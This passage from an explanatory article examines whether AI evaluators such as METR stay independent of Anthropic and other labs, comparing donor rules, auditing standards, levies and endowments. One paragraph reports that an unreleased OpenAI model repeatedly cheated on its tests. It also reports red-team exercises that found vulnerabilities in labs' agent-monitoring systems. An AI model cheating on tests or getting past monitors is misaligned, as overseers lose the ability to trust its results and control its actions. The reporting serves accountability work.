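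The second review was harsher. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, with an appendix on the differences. METR kept its unfavourable verdict in the updated version. Outsiders can rarely check whether an evaluator softened its criticism after the company responded, but publishing both versions lets them do so.

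METR has also done similar work on Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and found "a number of" vulnerabilities. METR also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly cheated on its tests. The two monitoring exercises show no obvious sign that METR went easier on Anthropic, though the testers' access and the severity of the flaws may have differed.

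The labs have some control over what METR can report. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and gave each company a private report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR could still publish a conclusion a company disliked, but it might have to leave out the evidence that would convince readers.

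None of these findings did Anthropic much harm. An evaluator could criticise a report's reasoning, get the company to improve it and stay on good terms with everyone. A recommendation to delay a profitable model, or to withdraw one already on sale, would test METR's independence more severely, and METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents might too. METR's index of updates listed no report on the incidents by 23 November, about two weeks after the first eight weeks would have ended. That is weak evidence of a delay, because the index also omits METR's August report on Hugging Face.

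Bass's theory would be hard to disprove with any METR report. He argues that METR can't risk harming Anthropic, but also that warnings about AI help Anthropic by creating excitement about its models and demand for rules that suit it. He could therefore interpret a mild report as protecting Anthropic and an alarming one as publicity for it. To test the theory, he would have to say in advance which finding METR would never publish.

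### Who gained from the attack

Critics soon extended the charge well beyond METR. On 17 September, Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) applied it to other organisations that warn about AI. The Blaze described effective altruism as "cultish" and METR's roots as "globalist". On 21 September, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI evaluators to the researchers who had advised social media companies on disinformation, and accused those researchers of censorship.

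Some of the criticism had little to do with Anthropic's money. Foundation for Freedom Online objected that Barnes had supported open borders, and that METR worked with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the US government. A view on immigration is not a financial interest in an AI lab, and RAND's government funding makes it, if anything, less exposed to Anthropic's share price. In the same article, the foundation also pointed out that investors in the labs support the institutions that assess those labs. Tallinn's grants to METR are an example.

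The Foundation for Freedom Online and Gyges both distrust METR but draw nearly opposite conclusions. Gyges worries that METR would have too little power over Anthropic and that embedding it could help the company avoid real oversight, while the Foundation worries that embedded evaluators would have too much power over what AI models may say and who may build them. Evidence that METR has a conflict of interest could support either replacing it with a government inspector or having no inspector at all.

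The second outcome would suit companies that do not want evaluators on their premises and political groups that oppose AI regulation. The publication Model Republic pointed to industry-linked groups with undisclosed donors that stood to gain from the attack. Anthropic's rivals could also gain, since the story tied Anthropic to accusations of self-dealing two months before its stock market listing. OpenAI's gain would be limited, because it had used METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in and would lose a credible witness if the public stopped trusting METR.

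Financial records can show whether a claim about METR's funding is true, whatever the critic's motive. An industry-funded critic could be right about Tallinn's grants, and a critic with no financial interest could be wrong about Good Ventures. Readers have good reason to ask who funds a critic and to look harder at claims that only an interested critic has made, such as the claim that Anthropic pays METR. But dismissing the charge because of its backers, without checking it, treats the critics much as Bass treats METR.

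## Rules and funding arrangements that protect independence

External safety organisations that publish funding rules are often strict about money from labs and their staff, but seldom limit money from donors who own lab shares. The dispute over METR was mostly about money from such donors. Other fields have dealt with similar conflicts by restricting what auditors may own or by making companies pay into a common pool.

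### What the groups' own rules allow

Transformer compared several groups' policies in March 2026. The table combines its findings with what METR and Epoch AI have published since. The last column covers money from people such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, or from grantmakers they fund.

| Organisation | Labs | Lab executives | Other lab employees | Donors linked to lab shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
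| METR | No cash, but uses free tokens | No | No | Yes |
| Tarbell Center | No | No | Not currently | Yes |
| Epoch AI | Yes, including paid projects | No stated rule | No stated rule | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI | Unclear | No published rule in March 2026 | No published rule in March 2026 | Yes |

METR's donation rule has the strictest wording. The version it described to Transformer in March covered executives but not every employee. METR now refuses gifts from anyone who works at a frontier lab.

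METR's conflict-of-interest policy is stricter for staff than for donors. Staff must meet the reasonable-person test that Bak-Coleman used to criticize METR, and METR promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. On donors, METR only "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders", according to Protos. That goal doesn't limit how much one donor can give, so METR could take half its budget from one Anthropic investor without violating it.

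Tarbell refuses money from frontier AI companies and their employees. Its news site, Transformer, says in its *Editorial standards and ethics* that a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly. Transformer cannot apply the same rule to its main funder, Coefficient Giving, because every reporter's salary depends partly on that funding. It discloses the funding instead.

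Epoch AI accepts money from AI labs but tries to control the terms. Its *Support us* page lists paid or joint projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Before taking on a project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. After the FrontierMath dispute, it also promised in *What is Epoch?* to keep ownership of future benchmarks and give labs equal access to them.

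Epoch also practises mission hedging by investing some of its funds in AI and chip companies, so its budget would depend partly on the industry's share prices even if none of its donors owned shares.

In March, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI (which does technical safety research) and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from lab employees. This doesn't mean that they accept such gifts, but without a rule, managers have to decide case by case, possibly after someone has offered a large gift. It would be easier to agree on a rule before Anthropic's lock-ups end in 2027.

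### Anthropic's rule for outside reviewers

Labs can also set conditions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, outside organisations review the company's reports on the risks of its models and publish their comments. Anthropic must arrange a review only if a report both covers models that could dramatically speed up AI research and, in its public version, leaves out information needed to judge its conclusions. The company has also sought reviews when the policy didn't require them.

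An organisation that reviews Anthropic may not have a financial interest in the company, and neither may the individual reviewers or anyone above them in the organisation. These people also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic should not pick a team that depends "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue, reputation and success, because reviewers should have reasons to be candid.

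The policy doesn't mention reviewers' donors. Suppose an Anthropic employee wants to support an evaluator, and consider three ways she could do it:

- She gives $1.66 million in cash. The evaluator acquires no interest in Anthropic, so it can still act as a reviewer.
- She gives 20,000 Anthropic shares, worth the same amount at the listing price. The evaluator now has a financial interest in Anthropic until it sells them, and a lock-up could delay the sale.
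- She puts the shares in a donor-advised fund, which sells them and sends the evaluator cash. The evaluator can again act as a reviewer.

Each gift funds the evaluator's work with the same person's Anthropic wealth, but the rule prevents only the second from going to an active reviewer.

Holden Karnofsky described a higher standard in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his explanation of the policy. He wanted reviewers to have "a broad lack of any connections" that could create a conflict "in reality or perception". He acknowledged that employees could become major donors to possible reviewers, which would make this standard hard to meet. An evaluator that got 40% of its income from Anthropic staff would probably fail Karnofsky's standard while meeting the written one. METR, which reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in October and November, avoids that problem through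 its ban on employee gifts.

Karnofsky also argued for caution about reviews because readers would tend to believe a reviewer over Anthropic, which could hardly defend itself in public by discussing confidential details. That worry is fair, but it also gives Anthropic a reason to prefer reviewers it expects to find reasonable.

In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve reviewers and to request a review. The July version of the policy kept those powers and left the conflict-of-interest rule unchanged, so Anthropic still selects the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval.

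### What "meaningfully independent" could mean

In the line Bak-Coleman quotes, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators asks for them to be "meaningfully independent." A lab's own safety team would clearly not qualify, but the phrase alone doesn't settle whether an evaluator would qualify if its largest donor owned shares in the lab.

Bak-Coleman thinks evaluators cannot establish their independence just by declaring it. He points to the careers of people such as Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight and previously worked for OpenAI and the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. But past jobs are an unreliable guide to independence, since Hedley organised a 2025 open letter opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company.

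Embedded evaluators resemble the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, as Bak-Coleman notes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs those inspectors, forbids them to own shares in the companies it regulates and moves them to another site after a few years. Plant owners fund most of this oversight through compulsory fees, but they can't choose or remove their inspectors. An embedded AI evaluator with no shares and no conflicted donors would still lack the inspectors' protection from removal if the lab could end its contract.

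Besides oil, Bak-Coleman cites tobacco as a comparison. In 2017 the cigarette company Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new charity, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The charity had its own board and rules meant to keep the company out of its research. Its first president, Derek Yach, had helped create the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty.

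The World Health Organization announced within weeks that it would not work with the foundation, and urged governments to do the same. In early 2018, 17 deans of North American public health schools said they would refuse its money. The foundation's legal independence did little to reassure them, since its only major donor, Philip Morris, sold cigarettes and would benefit if the foundation promoted the company's newer nicotine products. Philip Morris ended the arrangement in 2023 with a final payment of $122.5 million.

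Good Ventures is in a better position than the charity in the tobacco case, because Moskovitz does not run an AI lab and was funding AI safety before he invested in one. A testing charity set up and funded by a lab would be a closer match. The tobacco case still shows that experts may refuse to work with a charity because of where its money comes from, before it has published anything they could call biased.

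### How auditors' rules would treat a foundation's grant

The evaluator Apollo Research supports building an evaluation field modelled on larger, established industries in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Auditing is an obvious candidate, because auditors also check companies on behalf of people who can't see inside them.

US rules bar auditors from having any direct financial interest in a client, even one share. They also bar indirect interests, such as shares held through a trust, if they are material, meaning large enough to matter. A small holding in a diversified mutual fund that owns the client's shares is usually acceptable.

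Suppose an evaluator has a $10 million annual budget, $4 million of which comes from a foundation that keeps 43% of its assets in lab shares, the proportion the hypothetical foundation in the section on early investors reached at Anthropic's listing. The evaluator has no direct interest because it owns no lab shares. The grant would probably not count as an indirect interest either, because the evaluator owns no part of the foundation, and money already in its bank account keeps its value if the lab's shares collapse. It would count if the foundation had promised a fixed number of lab shares instead of dollars, because the gift's value would then follow the share price.

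The closest rule to this situation generally bars an auditor from borrowing from a client's directors and officers, or from a shareholder with significant influence over the client. If the rule applied to grants, it would bar Anthropic's founders from funding an evaluator that audited Anthropic. It probably would not bar Moskovitz, whose donated stake was at most 0.8% of the company.

There is also a general test. An auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge the client impartially. This is close to METR's own test, and the answer depends heavily on amounts. If the foundation cut all its grants in proportion to its losses, the effect of a fall in the lab's share price on the evaluator's budget would be:

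*budget lost = donor's share of the budget × lab shares as a share of the donor's assets × fall in the share price*

For the evaluator above, halving the price gives 40% × 43% × 50%, or 8.6% of the budget, which is $860,000, enough to pay several researchers. The table applies the same calculation to other donors.

| Donor's share of the evaluator's budget | Lab shares as a share of the donor's assets | Budget lost if the lab's share price halves |
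|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 43% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 43% | 19.4% |
| 40% | 2% | 0.4% |

A reasonable outsider might ignore the first and last cases and worry about the third. The formula leaves out the possibility that the foundation stops funding the evaluator because it dislikes a report. If that happened, the third evaluator would lose 90% of its budget, regardless of the share price.

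A ban on shareholders' money would give AI evaluation only one of auditing's protections. Companies pay their own auditors, an arrangement METR would not allow. It is tolerated in auditing partly because independent directors choose the auditor, a public regulator inspects the work and investors can sue. Auditors also work to agreed accounting standards, whereas experts still disagree about how to show that an AI model is safe.

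Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from January 2028. The developers would then hire their own auditors, as companies do for their financial accounts. METR, which takes no payment for risk assessments, would have to work for free, find someone else to pay, change its rule or leave the audits to others.

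### Disclosure and refusal

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. It reveals who the donors are and lets readers judge how large a tie is. Epoch publishes the amounts of most donations of $70,000 or more, and even names some people who gave through donor-advised funds. Its list shows that Coefficient Giving has provided about $48 million since 2022, around 96% of the donations with a published amount. Nearly half of that came from one grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. Readers can't do the same calculation for METR, which names donors without amounts. Epoch's list is incomplete, since it gives no prices for its work for labs.

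Disclosure does not remove the influence it reveals. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar, and some earned more if the guesses were too high. Those advisers gave even higher estimates when they knew their conflict would be disclosed, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. But a later study by Loewenstein and Sunita Sah found that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, the prospect of disclosing it made many of them avoid it. Safety groups can often turn donors down, so the later finding may apply to them better. The main drawbacks of disclosure are less privacy for donors and perhaps some lost gifts.

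A nonprofit that refuses a gift avoids the conflict of interest that gift would create. METR's rule bars Anthropic employees from donating, so none of them can threaten to stop. But the rule doesn't cover investors, and METR's supporters include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought Anthropic shares from FTX's bankruptcy estate.

Refusing money can also shift influence to evaluators with looser funding rules. Suppose two evaluators each have 30 staff, and Anthropic employees offer $20 million to either. The stricter one refuses, and the other accepts and doubles in size. The stricter group is as independent as before, but the other can now test more models and publish more reports, and governments are more likely to have heard of it. A common rule would prevent this only if most serious evaluators adopted it.

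### Limits on one donor and sales of lab shares

A nonprofit that accepts a donor's money can still limit that donor's share of its income. The international ethics code for accountants treats it as a problem when a listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's total fees, and the firm must normally give up the audit if this continues for five years. The limit makes it easier for the firm to survive losing the client, and an evaluator with the same limit could lose any single donor without closing.

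Few safety groups could meet such a limit now. To accept $22.7 million from Coefficient under a 15% cap, Epoch would have to raise about $150 million in total over the same period. Many of Coefficient's top grantees prefer a limit of 50%, which is more realistic but still leaves them vulnerable if their main funder withdraws.

A cap on each donor can also leave a group dependent on the wealth of one company. If seven people each gave 14% of a group's budget and all of them held mostly Anthropic shares, the group would satisfy a 15% cap while getting 98% of its money from Anthropic shareholders. To control this dependence, the group would need to limit the combined total from donors with large stakes in the same lab.

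A foundation can remove its financial stake in AI labs by selling its shares, and the groups it funds would not have to change anything. Its staff would still have the same friendships and opinions, so it might well choose the same grantees as before.

A foundation that sells its shares early can miss large gains. One that sold 0.5% of Anthropic at the March 2025 valuation would have received about $300 million for shares worth $7.5 billion at the listing, ignoring dilution. But the price could also have fallen. One compromise is to commit in advance to selling a fixed percentage every quarter, so that staff never have to decide whether to sell when an evaluator is about to publish bad news.

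### Long grants without conditions

A donor can also give up the power to react by paying for several years in advance, with no conditions on what the group studies. The group then worries less about renewal and can start a project the donor would not have chosen.

An endowment would protect an evaluator's independence even more. At a yearly payout of 5%, METR would need about $164 million to cover its old operating budget of $8.2 million indefinitely. That is slightly more than Coefficient gave to start Resolution, so a large funder could afford it. The evaluator would have to invest the money outside the labs, or its own finances would depend on their value.

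The donor still decides who receives such a grant, so long commitments don't reduce the selection effect. They also make mistakes harder to correct, because the donor could do little for years if the evaluator's work became poor or its leaders stopped publishing. Endowments suit groups with a good record better than new ones, and many AI safety groups are new.

### Levies and joint funding

A compulsory levy prevents funders from withholding money when they dislike a decision. Before 2002, the board that writes US accounting standards relied partly on voluntary contributions from companies and accounting firms. In 2001 Enron considered a donation to the equivalent international body, and its auditor asked in an email whether the money would bring access to the standard-setting process. After Enron collapsed, Congress required listed companies to pay a fee to support the American board, with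 larger companies generally paying more.

A similar levy on AI labs could be small. At 0.1% of revenue, a lab with $50 billion in annual sales would pay $50 million, about six times METR's old operating budget. An independent body could assign evaluators to labs and pay them from the levy, so that no lab could choose a lenient one.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pool that could start sooner. Frontier companies would contribute to a common AI Assessment Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together to provide the first money. The article argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the testing that will be needed. The pool would weaken the financial link between a lab and its evaluator, but if payment were voluntary, a lab could still stop contributing after a bad report.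 Its rivals would then have to replace its contribution or accept less testing.

Companies can't opt out of a compulsory levy, though they can still lobby legislators to reduce it or to appoint friendly people to run the pooled fund. A levy also requires a law, and one country's levy might not cover labs based elsewhere.

The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution. Since 1980 it has received most of its core funding, in roughly equal parts, from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, which the agency regulates. Neither funder chooses the studies; one committee of scientists oversees the research and a separate one reviews the results.

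The arrangement faced a difficult test in the 1990s, when industry groups disputed the findings of two large studies and demanded their data. The studies had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The Institute had a new team reanalyse both, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original results, which helped the case for stricter and more expensive pollution rules.

AI labs and a government could jointly fund something similar, and neither side could easily dismiss its findings as the other's propaganda. But each funder could still threaten to leave, and questions that neither wants to ask might go unanswered. The work could also be too slow, since the reanalysis took about three years and an AI lab might replace the model in question several times in that period.

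### Government money and other donors

Governments can pay for evaluations without asking labs or their shareholders. METR gets some support from the UK AI Security Institute and has a contract with the European AI Office. Government money reduces METR's dependence on private donors but exposes it to shifts in political priorities. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name a few months later, as both governments changed their priorities. A government that wants its country's labs to beat foreign rivals may also have reasons to avoid unfavorable findings about those labs.

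Karnofsky thinks government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on a particular company's risk practices. If he is right, a government could still pay an outside evaluator to do so. Doing the work inside government would also limit salaries, since most US federal employees can't earn much more than $200,000 a year, less than half of METR's highest advertised salary.

Donors whose money comes from elsewhere could diversify the field's funding faster. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and Packard, launched Humanity AI. They promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.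 If the coalition divided the money equally among the five subjects, security would get $20 million a year, and some of that might not go to the catastrophic risks that METR and similar groups study.

These foundations have different advisers and beliefs, which could do more to counter the selection effect than any rule about shares. Packard already supports METR. The foundations may also fund groups that Coefficient would never consider. But they have their own priorities, and grantees could learn to please them too.

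Some large foundations have stakes in the labs. The Ford Foundation was reportedly among the buyers of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024. Large endowments also tend to hold index funds, which include Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, and many will own some Anthropic shares now that the company is listed. A ban on donors with any stake in the labs would exclude almost every large foundation. If lab shares make up 2% of a foundation's assets and their price halves, the foundation loses 1% of its assets, which is less than an endowment can lose in a bad week on the stock market.
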